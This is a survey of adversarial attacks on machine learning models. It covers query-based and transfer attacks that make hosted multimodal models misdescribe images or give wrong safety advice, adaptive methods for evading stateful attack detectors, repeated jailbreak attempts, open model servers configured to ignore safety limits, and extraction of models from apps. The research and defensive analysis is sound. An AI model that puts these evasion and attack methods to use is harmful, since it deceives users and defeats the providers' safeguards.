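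In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) changed all of a picture's numbers at once in random directions. Suppose a picture has only three numbers, and the true slopes of its "dog" score are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. The attacker doesn't know these slopes, but can pick a direction, such as "raise the first and third numbers and lower the second", and query the model a short step forward and a short step back. Comparing the two scores gives the slope along that direction, 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. The attacker multiplies the direction by its slope, does the same for other directions, and averages the results to estimate the three original slopes.

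| Direction | Slope along it | Direction × slope |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.2 | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) |
| (1, 1, −1) | 0.0 | (0.0, 0.0, 0.0) |
| (1, −1, 1) | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.6, 0.6) |
| (−1, 1, 1) | −0.4 | (0.4, −0.4, −0.4) |
| Average | | (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) |

The average equals the true gradient. With three numbers, this method takes eight queries instead of six. With a large picture, however, the attacker can stop long before the average is accurate, because a rough estimate that points broadly uphill is enough to take the next step.

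Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries for each estimate. They tested the method on Inception-v3, a public image classifier that they ran themselves, by trying to make it give each of 1,000 photographs a randomly chosen wrong label. The method succeeded for 99.2% of the photographs, with a median of 11,550 queries, or about 230 estimates. Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so one full two-sided estimate would have needed 536,406 queries, 46 times the median for a whole attack.

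The researchers then attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels images. The service returned a varying number of labels with confidence scores that were not probabilities, and Google did not publish the full list of possible labels. The researchers started with a photograph of a dog and gradually moved it toward a photograph of skiers, while keeping "dog" among the labels returned. The final image looked like the skiers, but the service labeled it "dog" with a score of 91%. The result shows that a targeted attack on a large commercial service was possible in 2018. It is weak evidence of how often such an attack would succeed, because the paper shows only one picture and gives no query count for it, and the researchers allowed twice as large a change as in their tests on Inception-v3.

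*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes an even simpler method, which doesn't estimate a gradient. It picks a random direction from a fixed set, adds it to or subtracts it from the input, and keeps the change if the score moves the right way. Guo and colleagues also tried it on Google Cloud Vision, and they report that the program is under 20 lines long.

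### Walking along the boundary

Without scores, the attacker usually cannot tell whether a small change to a picture helped. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, therefore started from a picture that the model already labeled as the attacker wanted. Lowd and Meek had similarly started from an accepted message when attacking spam filters.

Suppose an attacker wants a picture that looks like a cat but gets the label "Dalmatian". They start with a photograph of a Dalmatian and move it toward a photograph of a cat in small random steps. Each step has a sideways part, which keeps the distance to the cat photograph the same, and a shorter part toward the cat photograph. If the model still returns "Dalmatian", the attacker keeps the step; otherwise they discard it. The sideways moves let the picture follow the boundary between "Dalmatian" and other labels to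 a place closer to the cat photograph. If each successful step removes 1% of the remaining distance, about 460 successful steps reduce the distance to a hundredth of its original value.

In the published example, which used a model on the researchers' own computer, people would have seen only a cat after about 10,000 queries. In an untargeted test on another local model, the method used an average of 1.2 million queries per picture before it stopped improving. The number of queries needed thus depends heavily on how faint the change has to be. Later work has tried to reduce that number, including *ADBA* (2024), which compares possible directions using labels alone.

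Brendel and colleagues also attacked two models hosted by Clarifai, one trained to recognize more than 500 brands and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned scores, but the researchers gave their program only the top name. They show five successful examples for each model but report no success rate or query count. Clarifai's models were harder to fool than the local ones. A few pictures needed only changes as faint as those that fooled the local models, but for most the squared error was at least ten thousand times larger, and some had slightly visible noise.

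### Public models as surrogates

Attackers can avoid querying the target and training a surrogate by using published models. Early results were weak for targeted attacks. Ilyas and colleagues cite a 2017 attack on Clarifai in which only 18% of the targeted examples made on a group of public models worked. Combining public models with a few queries worked better for untargeted attacks. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 surrogates against Google Cloud Vision and changed the top label for 91 of 100 images, using an average of 2.9 queries per image.

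Many of today's hosted language models also accept pictures. They convert each picture into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which the language model then processes along with the text. Public models such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, produce embeddings too. An attacker can therefore take a source picture s and a target picture t and look for an altered picture x that solves

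maximize Σ cos(f(x), f(t)), with |xᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

Here f(x) is the embedding that one surrogate gives to x, the sum runs over all the surrogates, and the cosine measures how close two embeddings are in direction. A person who looks at x sees s, but the hosted model describes t if it has learned embeddings similar to the surrogates'. The attacker can make x without querying the hosted model and needs only one query to use it.

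In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used three versions of CLIP as surrogates and changed each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. At each step they matched the embedding of a random crop of the altered picture to that of the target, which spread recognizable details of the target across the picture. Matching whole pictures brought the embeddings closest together on the surrogates but transferred worst to other models, presumably because the changes exploited quirks of the surrogates.

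With 100 pictures, the attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 94% on o1, 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 29 to 37% on three Claude models. The long reasoning o1 does before answering hardly helped, and the researchers suggest that such reasoning works only on text, after the model has already misread the picture. Lowering the limit on the changes to 4 out of 255 helped much more, cutting the success rate on GPT-4o to 26%.

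These tests defined success loosely. The hosted model described both the altered picture and the target picture, another language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success. Li and colleagues also listed keywords for each target, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o's descriptions of the altered pictures matched at least half of the keywords in 54% of cases and all of them in 13%.

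Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used 1,000 pairs of pictures and required a similarity of at least 0.5 for an attack to count as a success. They gave Li and colleagues' method five surrogates instead of three. On newer models, it succeeded in 22% of cases against GPT-5.4 and 54% against Claude Opus 4.8. Because both the threshold and the models had changed, the drop from 95% on OpenAI's models doesn't measure how much those models had improved. For Claude, the rate rose despite the stricter threshold.

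Jia and colleagues' method also matches small regions of the two pictures and varies brightness and color while it searches, so that the result depends less on any one surrogate. They tested it in August 2026 on then-recent models. The table compares these results with those for slightly older models and for an improved version of Li and colleagues' method.

| Hosted model | Improved version of the 2025 method | Jia and colleagues' method |
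|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55% | 81% |

The newer GPT and Claude models were somewhat harder to fool than their predecessors, while the newer Gemini was slightly easier. In every row, the better attack raised the success rate by more than the newer model lowered it. New versions are not always harder to fool, since *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

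Hosting still gives some protection. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) finds that direct transfer is less effective on commercial models than on open ones, because the surrogates resemble the commercial models less. Getting good results required combining several surrogates and varying the input.

### From wrong captions to wrong advice

People ask these models whether a photograph is genuine or a product is safe, and a wrong answer may matter more than a wrong caption. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used public CLIP models and a basic technique from 2016 to alter eight photographs of well-documented historical events so that they resembled the phrase "fake news" to those models. They then asked six hosted models whether the pictures were real. The share of answers that called the events fake ranged from 37.5% for Claude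 Opus 4.6 to 100% for a Gemini 3 model, with GPT-5.4 at 67.5%.

In another test, five of six models mistook an altered picture of an acne drug that can cause birth defects for a prenatal supplement, and said in all five attempts that it was safe in pregnancy. The sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognized the drug and gave a warning. This picture needed a limit on pixel changes of 32 out of 255, four times the study's usual limit. Pictures with prominent text are harder to disguise, probably because the models can read the words.

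Zhang and colleagues also altered ten explicit images in ten ways each to make models mistake them for toys. Two commercial detection services flagged all the originals but none of the altered versions. Three image generators refused to turn the originals into cartoons but accepted 70% to 100% of the altered versions, depending on the model and the toy. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't prevent this, because the model is responding properly to a picture it has misidentified.

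The same weakness appears in ordinary products as well as in APIs. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) takes its examples from the browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which all described an altered image of a panda as a dog.

### Hidden scores, robust training and query limits

Ilyas and colleagues measured how many more queries an attack needs when a model's owner withholds scores. The median rose from 11,550 queries to 49,624 when the attacker could see only the top label and its score. It rose to 2.7 million when the attacker could see only the label, though the attack still succeeded for 90% of the pictures. At Clarifai's 2018 price, withholding all scores would raise the attacker's cost from about $28 to $6,500 per picture.

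Their label-only method needs many queries because it builds a substitute for the score by adding random noise to the picture 50 times and counting how often the model still returns the wanted label. Brendel and colleagues' example reached a convincing picture after about 10,000 queries, which suggests that working without scores can require far fewer extra queries, although this is one picture and it did not have to stay within a fixed ε. Withholding scores does not protect against an adversarial example made on a public surrogate.

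Some owners have tried to hide the gradient instead. In defensive distillation, the owner trains a second model on the first one's probabilities in a way that makes the second model's gradient almost vanish. This stops simple white-box attacks, but two groups got around it in tests on local models. Brendel and colleagues walked along the boundary, which needs no gradient. Papernot and colleagues used the gradient of a surrogate that had not been trained this way.

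Adversarial training, in which the owner adds adversarial examples to the training data, did better in Papernot and colleagues' tests. When the training digits were altered by up to 30% of the pixel range, a local model misread 1.3% of the surrogate's examples of the same strength and 10.3% of stronger ones. When the training examples were half as strong, the error rates at those same two attack strengths were 38.5% and 71.3%. The owner therefore has to anticipate how large the attacker's changes will be. Results for handwritten digits also may not carry over to a model that describes any photograph.

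A provider can also clean pictures before the model processes them. Jia and colleagues tested six cleaning methods on six commercial models, using 100 pairs of pictures. Without cleaning, their attack succeeded in 85.5% of cases. JPEG compression, which most photographs undergo anyway, lowered this to 80.3%. The most effective method, a network that reconstructs the picture, lowered it to 58.7%. Cleaning also removes detail from honest customers' pictures.

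The effect of a query limit is easier to calculate than to test. If a provider allowed 1,000 queries per account per day, the 800 queries that trained a surrogate for Amazon's model would fit within one day. An attack needing 11,550 queries would take 12 days, and one needing 2.7 million would take more than seven years. With 100 accounts, the longest attack would take 27 days, and campaigns against language models have since used networks of accounts. Ilyas and colleagues describe rate limits as a serious obstacle to earlier methods, but they did not impose a realistic limit in their tests.

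Repeating a harmful request also makes it more likely to get past a language model's safeguards at least once. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), plainly worded harmful requests succeeded in 14% of single attempts, averaged over six mostly older models, but 30% of the requests succeeded at least once when repeated.

### Comparing successive queries

An attacker who estimates gradients sends dozens of nearly identical pictures at every step, which few honest customers do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed that a provider keep a record of each customer's recent queries, with each picture converted by a neural network into a short list of numbers. The detector measures the average distance from each new query to its nearest neighbors in the record, and if that distance is too small, the provider closes the account. An attacker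 can spread the queries across many accounts, but has to keep replacing the ones the provider closes.

*Blacklight* (2022), by Li, Shan and colleagues, compares each query with queries from all customers, so using more accounts doesn't help an attacker avoid detection. It rounds the pixel values, computes short codes called hashes from overlapping stretches of the picture, and keeps a selection of them as a fingerprint. Two pictures that share enough hashes count as a match. In the researchers' tests, Blacklight detected all eight attacks, often after a handful of queries, and rejecting the matching queries stopped every attack from finishing.

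Those attacks mostly sent their queries without regard to the detector. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) designed attacks that adapt to it. Their attacker uses rejections to learn how different two queries must be to count as unrelated, then keeps later queries that far apart while still making progress toward fooling the model. This raised success rates against Blacklight and similar detectors from almost 0% to almost 100% on several image datasets. A provider that quietly returned wrong answers instead of rejecting queries would give the attacker less to learn from, but it would also mislead any honest customer who triggered the detector.

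In response, *Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) proposes a detector that compares the changes between successive queries instead of the queries themselves. An attacker can space out the pictures, but the changes may still follow a pattern that comes from the search method. The detector held up better than earlier ones, including against attackers who knew about it. Given how the earlier detectors fared, it would be unwise to rely on this result before other teams have tried to break the detector.

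Most of these studies count all queries equally. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue that this misjudges how hard it is to attack a security filter, because flagged queries set the attacker back more than others. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter might send a thousand harmless pictures without consequence but lose the account after ten banned ones. Brendel and colleagues' method aims for about half of its sideways moves to fail, and each failure would be a flagged upload. An attack with 10,000 queries could therefore produce thousands of flags and use up hundreds of accounts.

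Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned existing attacks to cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, though the redesigned attacks often need many more queries in total. They still trigger many flags, so a filter that suspends accounts is probably better protected against them than it appears from the raw query counts. The extra queries also give a detector more traffic to examine.

Defenses that examine a customer's query history do not help against an attacker who prepares the picture without any queries, as the spammer does with an offline surrogate. These defenses are strongest against the methods of 2017 to 2019, but attacks on today's hosted models need hardly any queries.

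### Attacks without an opponent

The researchers ran these attacks from their own accounts and, in the case of MetaMind, Amazon and Google, on models they had created themselves. Papernot and colleagues give this as the reason their work did no damage, and they informed all three companies. As far as the published accounts show, providers seldom tried to recognize the researchers' queries, close their accounts or change the model during an attack. The detectors' designers and critics tested them in laboratories, not on a busy service where honest customers also upload near-identical pictures, such as successive frames of a video.

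Each success rate also describes a particular model on a particular date. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) warns that a provider's updates can change the results of the same test, and that the rates for the tested models don't show that every other model or application is equally vulnerable.

A real attacker's success rate could be higher or lower than these. Zhang and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds, because an attacker can try several versions of a picture in private and publish only one that works. That holds as long as nobody notices the private attempts and the public product behaves like the one used for testing. A provider could make the attack fail more often by linking the attempts or by putting a second model with different weaknesses in front of the first, but experiments without an active defender cannot show how much more often.

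## Counts of readable models in apps, operating systems and web pages

Anyone can download and unpack an Android app's installation package, so researchers can count readable models without the developers' help. Several teams have done so since 2018, in samples of thousands to millions of apps. Their percentages differ a lot, partly because some teams counted apps and others counted models, and partly because they disagreed about whether to classify disguised models as protected.

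### How researchers find models in apps

Models in Android apps are usually stored in the package's "assets" folder or among its raw resources, according to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025). The easiest way to find them is by file name, since a file ending in .tflite is almost certainly a model. But when Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) checked 100 machine learning apps by hand for *Mind Your Weight(s)*, they found 24 that followed no clear naming convention, including some that used generic endings such as .bin and .dat.

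The software that runs the model is a better clue that an app uses machine learning. Frameworks such as TensorFlow leave recognizable names in an app's compiled code, and Xu, Liu and colleagues searched for the signatures of 16 frameworks in *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (2018). Sun and colleagues combined signatures with file and folder names. In a test on apps with known contents, their tool missed 30 of the 219 that used machine learning and wrongly flagged none of the 219 that didn't, so their count is probably too low. Searching packages also misses any model that an app downloads after installation. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that had machine learning libraries but no model, and these apps presumably download one later.

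To tell whether a model file is encrypted, Sun and colleagues measured its entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the file's bytes that have the value i, from 0 to 255. A file with only one value scores 0, and a file in which all 256 values are equally common scores 8. Encryption makes bytes look random, so encrypted files score close to 8, while most unencrypted models score between 3.5 and 7.5. Compressed files also score high, and the researchers excluded them by file type. They set the threshold for encryption at 7.99. This is strict for small files, because 10,000 random bytes don't spread evenly over 256 values and typically score only about 7.98. A few small encrypted models may therefore have passed as readable.

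### Counts from Android app stores

Xu and colleagues studied the 500 most downloaded free apps in each of Google Play's 33 categories, 16,500 in all. In September 2018, 211 of them used deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. These were 1.3% of the apps but accounted for 11.9% of the downloads. Developers had encrypted 19.2% of the models the researchers found and obfuscated 39.2%, which means disguising their contents, for example by removing descriptive text. Xu and colleagues called the remaining models trivial to extract. These made up 41.6% of the total if no model was both encrypted and obfuscated.

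Sun and colleagues counted only encryption as protection, because obfuscation makes a model harder to understand but doesn't stop anyone from reusing it. By their standard, 80.8% of the models in the 2018 study were unprotected.

A study of 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores found 1,468 that used machine learning on the device. Of these, 602 (41%) did not encrypt their models at all. On Google Play, 74% of the machine learning apps were unprotected, compared with 34% on 360 Mobile Assistant, a Chinese store that supplied more than three quarters of them and so largely determines the overall figure. Many apps in the sample used face or ID card recognition software from specialist companies such as SenseTime, which have a business reason to protect the models they sell. More than 79% of the apps built on SenseTime's framework had encrypted models, compared with around 20% of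 those built on TensorFlow.

Of the 6,522 models, 4,254 were unencrypted. The paper gives this share as 77%, but it is actually 65%. The share is higher than for apps partly because an app that encrypts only one of its three models is not among the 602 apps, but its other two models still count as unencrypted.

In *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications*, Li, Dang and colleagues searched a much larger archive of 7,259,232 Android apps, with data up to 2021. They identified 56,682 that used AI, including apps that called hosted models, and collected 23,466 model files. Using the same entropy threshold, they found 520 encrypted models. They report this as 0.25%, but 520 out of 23,466 is 2.2%.

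| Study | Apps searched | Denominator | Share without encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 16,500 | models found in deep learning apps | 80.8% |
| Sun and colleagues | 46,753 | 1,468 apps | 41% |
| Sun and colleagues | 46,753 | 6,522 models | 65% |
| Li and colleagues | 7,259,232 | 23,466 models | 97.8% |

The samples are too different for the rows to show a trend over time. Google Play supplied 89% of the AI apps in the largest study, and the archive that study used covers far more than the popular or recently updated apps that the other two teams chose. It seems safe to conclude that most models in Android apps were unencrypted up to 2021, and that the exceptions came disproportionately from companies that sell models.

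*All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 200,000 Android apps. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks and defenses, gives the 2024 study's model count as about 16,500. That number may be a mix-up, since Xu and colleagues searched exactly 16,500 apps. Nayan and colleagues confuse apps with models when they describe the 211 deep learning apps of 2018 as 211 models. The review's table lists two rates for the 2024 study, 48.81% for "all" and 33.83% for "unique", so the result depends heavily on whether copies of the same model count separately.

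### Encrypted models that researchers could still read

Sun and colleagues also tested how often they could copy an encrypted model from a phone's memory after the app had decrypted it. They reported success for 66% of the apps that protect their models. Later work often repeats this figure, but it comes from a small sample. The researchers picked 82 of the 866 apps with encrypted models and could run the machine learning feature in only 29, because many of the others required a local phone number or bank account. They extracted models from 18 apps, which is 62% of the 29 and 22% of the 82.

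The 18 successful extractions also affect many other apps, because developers often buy the same models. Only 22% of the encrypted models in the sample were unique to a single app, and one model, which checks that a camera is looking at a live person, appeared in 81 apps. In total, the extracted models appeared in 347 apps. Carefully encrypting a purchased model does little to protect it if another customer of the same supplier has already exposed it.

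Later researchers had less success with the same method. In a pilot study, *THEMIS* (2025) tried it on several apps and failed to extract nearly half of the encrypted models. Nayan and colleagues add that this kind of extraction can't be done on a large scale because someone has to get each app to run its model. By contrast, a script can read unencrypted files from many apps.

### Apps that carry language models

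These counts cover small models. The median deep learning model in the 2018 study used 2.47 MB of memory, whereas a language model for a phone can take up a thousand times as much. *Less Is More* (2026) follows the development of an Android game that offers players one of two language models, depending on their phone. The larger, Gemma 4 E2B, is a file of about 2.6 GB and needs at least 8 GB of memory. The developers dropped five other models that had appeared in the code, several because they were too large.

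No one seems to have counted the readable language models in apps, so there is no figure to compare with the older studies. *LLMs in Mobile Apps* (2025) analyzed 149 open-source Android apps with a language model component, but most were chatbots, followed by other uses of AI services, and the sample came from the code-sharing site GitHub rather than an app store. A count would also need different methods, because developers are unlikely to put a 2.6 GB file in the installation package, and searching packages would therefore miss many of these models. In a case like the game's, a readable file reveals little, because anyone can download both of its models from their makers.

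### Models in Apple's operating systems

Apple's operating systems contain hundreds of small models that filter text messages, suggest apps, analyze photos and predict when a battery will finish charging. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) published what they believe is the first systematic security study of these models. They collected 1,137 files and bundles in Core ML, Apple's model format, from eight sources. Six were system images for iPhones, iPads, Apple TVs and Macs. The other two were an iPhone X and a virtual iPhone that the researchers had jailbroken, meaning they had removed Apple's restrictions on what software can do.

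The virtual iPhone alone held 320 model files, but the total includes many copies. All 22 of the iPad's models in one format are identical to the iPhone's, and 84 of the 100 compiled bundles from the Apple TV match others in the collection.

The researchers looked for readable parameters by sampling up to 64 KB of each weight file and testing whether the bytes made sense as ordinary numbers. They found readable parameters in 368 of the 1,137 items, or 32%. They recognized no encryption in any of the formats, so the result doesn't show that Apple encrypts the other 769. They regard 368 as a lower bound because their scan could miss parameters outside the samples. However, 43 of the 281 weight files that passed did so only because every number in the sample was the same, which could also be padding. Those 43 files hold 192 of the 370 MiB that the study reports as readable.

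The researchers also converted 155 compiled bundles into a form that standard tools can load, which let them run the models on a Mac and test as many altered inputs as they liked. They ran about 82,000 tests. For several models, at least one kind of alteration changed the output every time. Many of the alterations were crude, such as multiplying all the inputs by ten or setting half of them to zero. An outsider has no obvious way to make such changes to the measurements a phone takes of its own battery.

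An outsider can reach Apple's message filter by sending a text. The filter sorts messages into promotional and transactional, with separate models for different languages and regions. The version for Indian English labeled all 20 test messages correctly. Inserting zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, between the letters changed the model's answer on 13 of the 20. Replacing Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same changed it on ten.

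Even if the 20 messages had been a random sample of real messages, 13 changes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The result also overstates what a spammer would gain, because at least three of the 13 changes must have turned a transactional message into a promotional one, since the accuracies in the paper imply that the set had ten messages of each kind.

The result for the US English filter is weaker evidence. The model takes a table of numbers instead of text, with 256 numbers for each of 512 positions, and the researchers could not find the component that turns a message into that table. They built a substitute that gives every character its own fixed list of random-looking numbers. With this substitute, zero-width characters changed 14 of 20 answers. But Apple's real component might discard invisible characters before they reach the model, in which case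 the attack would have no effect. The researchers call their figure an approximate upper bound for the filter on actual phones.

A scammer may not need invisible characters. The filters labeled eight or nine of ten unaltered phishing messages, all written by the researchers, as transactional. The filters are meant to sort out advertising, so this is more a gap in their coverage than a successful attack. The researchers recorded only the models' labels and did not check which folder a phone would put the messages in.

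The researchers also altered models. One small model decides whether to group a user's notifications or other events or to show the most recent, and its weight file is only 208 bytes. Overwriting 16 of those bytes, or four weights, changed the answer for seven of eight test inputs and produced a tie for the eighth. The system did not check the file before using it. This worked only on the jailbroken virtual iPhone, and restarting it restored the original model. Apple keeps system files on a sealed volume, which even an attacker with full administrator rights can't write to on an ordinary device. The researchers loaded the altered model and read its output themselves, and did not see any part of the system act on an altered answer.

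Agyemang and colleagues sent Apple three reports. One described a hand gesture model that crashes any app that loads it, and the other two concerned internal build codes and a storage path left in the files. Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three reports because the issues did not cross a security boundary, and the researchers agree. They chose not to report the missing check on weight files or the phishing result, so Apple's replies are not evidence of how serious those two findings are.

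### Models in web pages

When a web page includes a model, the page's script downloads the model's files from a server, much as a browser downloads a picture. A software library then builds the model and runs it on the visitor's own processor or graphics chip. *TensorFlow.js* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2019) describes a widely used library for this, which lets developers move models between Python, the usual language for training, and JavaScript, the language of web pages.

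A web page may send visitors the same model that its owner runs elsewhere. *Browser Immune System (BIS)* (2026) describes a security threat detection model whose files run both in Chrome and on a server. The fastest version took a median of 0.54 seconds per question on a laptop. It chose the right answer 80.7% of the time in Chrome and 84.2% on the server.

Researchers don't seem to have counted how many web pages carry readable models, or examined the models built into Chrome the way Agyemang and colleagues examined Apple's. The web is harder to survey than an app store because no catalog lists every page. A page may also download its model only after a visitor logs in or clicks a button, so a program that only opens pages would miss it.

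Encrypting a model has the same weakness in a browser as on a phone. For example, one Android app ran its text recognition model in a built-in browser window. An encrypted script arrived while the app was running, decrypted the model and used it. Sun and colleagues found the decrypted model in the phone's memory.

### Service keys and open model servers

An app that relies on a hosted model can accidentally give outsiders query access to the model. Each request includes a service key, which works like a password and lets the provider know which customer to bill. If a developer puts the key in the app, anyone who unpacks the app can send queries at the developer's expense. To the provider, these queries look like they come from the developer's own customers. Developers can avoid this by keeping the key on their own server and routing requests through that server.

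Sun and colleagues found software for calling Google's, Amazon's or Baidu's hosted AI services in 1,341 of the apps they studied, almost as many as had models on the device. They did not check for keys to these services, so at most 1,341 of the apps could have leaked one. They also found that developers who buy a model often leave its license file unprotected in the app, even though the software checks that license before it decrypts the model. Someone who copies the license file might be able to use the model without paying or breaking any encryption.

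People who run language models on their own computers can also open them to strangers by mistake. Ollama, a popular free program for running them, accepts requests only from the same computer by default, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, recorded 175,108 open Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days.

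Far fewer hosts were open at any one time. In the scans, 36% of the hosts appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for roughly three quarters of all appearances. More than half of the hosts were on networks that include home internet providers. These providers often change their customers' addresses, so some computers may be counted more than once in the total.

The weights on these servers are mostly public, because the three most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, which anyone can download. Visitors instead get free computing power, with no account and no provider watching for abuse. SentinelLABS warns that criminals could use it to write spam or phishing messages, and that a model connected to private documents might reveal them. It also found at least 201 hosts with standard instructions for the model to ignore its safety limits.

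SentinelLABS considers tool use the most serious risk because a model that can run code or call other software can do more damage than one that only writes text. Just over 48% of the hosts advertised models that support tools, but the owners may not have connected any. The scans also show only that strangers could have used these servers, not how many did.

### Whether a readable model is usable or valuable

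An attacker who copies a model file may still be unable to use it. Nayan and colleagues point out that the attacker also has to know what the model does, what form its inputs take and what its outputs mean, and may have to work this out from the app's code. DeMistify, a research tool from 2024, avoids this problem by adding code to an app so that an outsider can run its model for their own purposes without understanding the model file. It made models reusable in 1,250 of the 1,511 popular apps tested, or 82.73%.

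Attackers also cannot evade every model whose file they can read. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 245 models from 62,583 apps and found that existing programs for making adversarial examples worked directly on only 16 of them (6.53%). With methods adapted to real apps, they raised this to 116 models (47.35%).

Many of the models in these counts may not be worth stealing. Huang, Hu and Chen studied hundreds of Android apps in *Robustness of on-device Models* (2021) and found that many of their models resembled each other, and that developers had often adapted them from public ones. Li, Dang and colleagues found 175 apps that used a public model under a new name. They looked only for exact copies of 90 public models, so they would have missed any that a developer had changed. Losing an adapted model does its owner less harm, but the model can be easier to fool, because the attacker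 can use the public original as a surrogate. Huang, Hu and Chen attacked ten apps this way and succeeded with all ten.

Other models are worth money. Sun and colleagues cite a price of $50,000 to $200,000 a year for an offline license to one company's face recognition software. They also estimate that developing a commercial model could cost about $772,000, but $725,000 of that is a year's pay for five engineers on a hypothetical project. Nobody has estimated what the models in these counts are worth, and a renamed public model and a model that checks faces for a bank count equally in a percentage of readable files.

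The counts also can't show whether anyone other than the researchers has copied these models, because to a developer, downloading an app to unpack it looks the same as an ordinary installation. The license files come closest to evidence of misuse. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases of apps from different companies using the same model license, including one license shared by 12 companies. They consider illegal use likely, though some of the companies may have had the same owner or hired the same contractor.

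## Laboratory attacks on shipped models and on their protections

Someone who has copied a model out of an app can work out on their own computer which inputs would fool it. To harm another person, they must also get an altered input, an altered app or a measuring device to the victim's phone or camera. Researchers have mostly studied the first step, which needs only the attacker's own device, and their success rates usually cover only that step.

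### Why a packaged model has no gradient

White-box attacks work best with the gradient of the model's score. Training software computes this gradient by working backward from the output, using a rule for the derivative of each operation. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* that TensorFlow Lite (now called LiteRT), the most common format on phones, offers no way to do this. The software that runs an app's model computes only the model's answers, because the app needs nothing else.

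Packaging also changes the numbers. To save space and time, developers often convert the weights from 32-bit decimals to whole numbers between 0 and 255, a step called quantization. The file keeps a scale and a zero point as well, from which anyone can calculate the approximate weight:

weight = (stored value − zero point) × scale.

Suppose the three-word spam classifier, with weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, uses a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 128. The file then stores the weights as 228, 78 and 153. Training software can't compute gradients through operations on whole numbers like these. But an attacker can use the formula to recover the three weights from the file, and for a linear classifier the weights are the gradient of the sum z.

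### From the file to an adversarial example

Early attacks got around the problem by taking the gradient from a surrogate model. Huang, Hu and Chen searched for the public model most similar to each app's model and used it to make their adversarial pictures. They succeeded with all ten of the apps they attacked, counting an attack as a success if the app's model misread at least one altered picture. They tried 11 attack methods with ten pictures per app, and counted a picture only if people could not see the alteration. On average, 23% of the pictures fooled the app's model, compared with 7% when the surrogate was a randomly chosen public model.

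The averages ranged from 4% for an app that judges whether fruit has gone bad to 57% for one that classifies skin cancers. The skin cancer model was also the most similar to its public parent. However, randomly chosen surrogates fooled it on three pictures out of ten under ten of the 11 methods, and they fooled a Pokémon classifier on two out of ten under all 11. Because these counts barely varied between methods, the models may misread a few of the pictures after almost any disturbance, or perhaps without one.

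In *Smart App Attack* (2022), two of the three researchers improved the surrogate by training the public parent to decide only whether a picture belongs to one chosen class, such as stop signs. In a test with 50 pictures of stop signs, the share that fooled a traffic sign model rose from 34% with the public parent alone to 72% with the new surrogate. It reached 78% when they trained the surrogate to tell stop signs from the sign that the target model most often confused with them.

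They then reported success against 38 of 53 real apps, or 72%. They had started with 394 apps that contained models, but set aside 280 that used only Google's unmodified models and 61 in which they did not find an adapted public model. They counted an attack as successful if altered pictures of the chosen class deceived the app without a person noticing the change, a definition that doesn't specify how many pictures had to work. Some attacks failed because the app had no file listing the model's labels, and others because the researchers could not find enough pictures for a rare task such as recognizing prostate cancer. The 47% that Deng and Chen achieved on 245 models is probably a better guide to apps in general, because they did not limit their sample to models adapted from known public ones.

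Zhou and colleagues avoided the need for a surrogate by converting the app's own model back into a format that supports gradients. They tried to convert 244 models from recent Google Play apps to PyTorch, a common training framework, through an exchange format called ONNX. Existing converters succeeded on only 16. Their tool, REOM, repairs each model partway through the conversion. It uses the formula above to turn the stored numbers back into decimal weights, and replaces operations that exist only on phones with combinations of basic ones. If a developer has invented an operation, REOM looks for a standard one with a similar name and checks that the two give nearly the same outputs for 100 random inputs. REOM converted 226 of the 244 models (92.6%). Custom or outdated operations caused all 18 failures.

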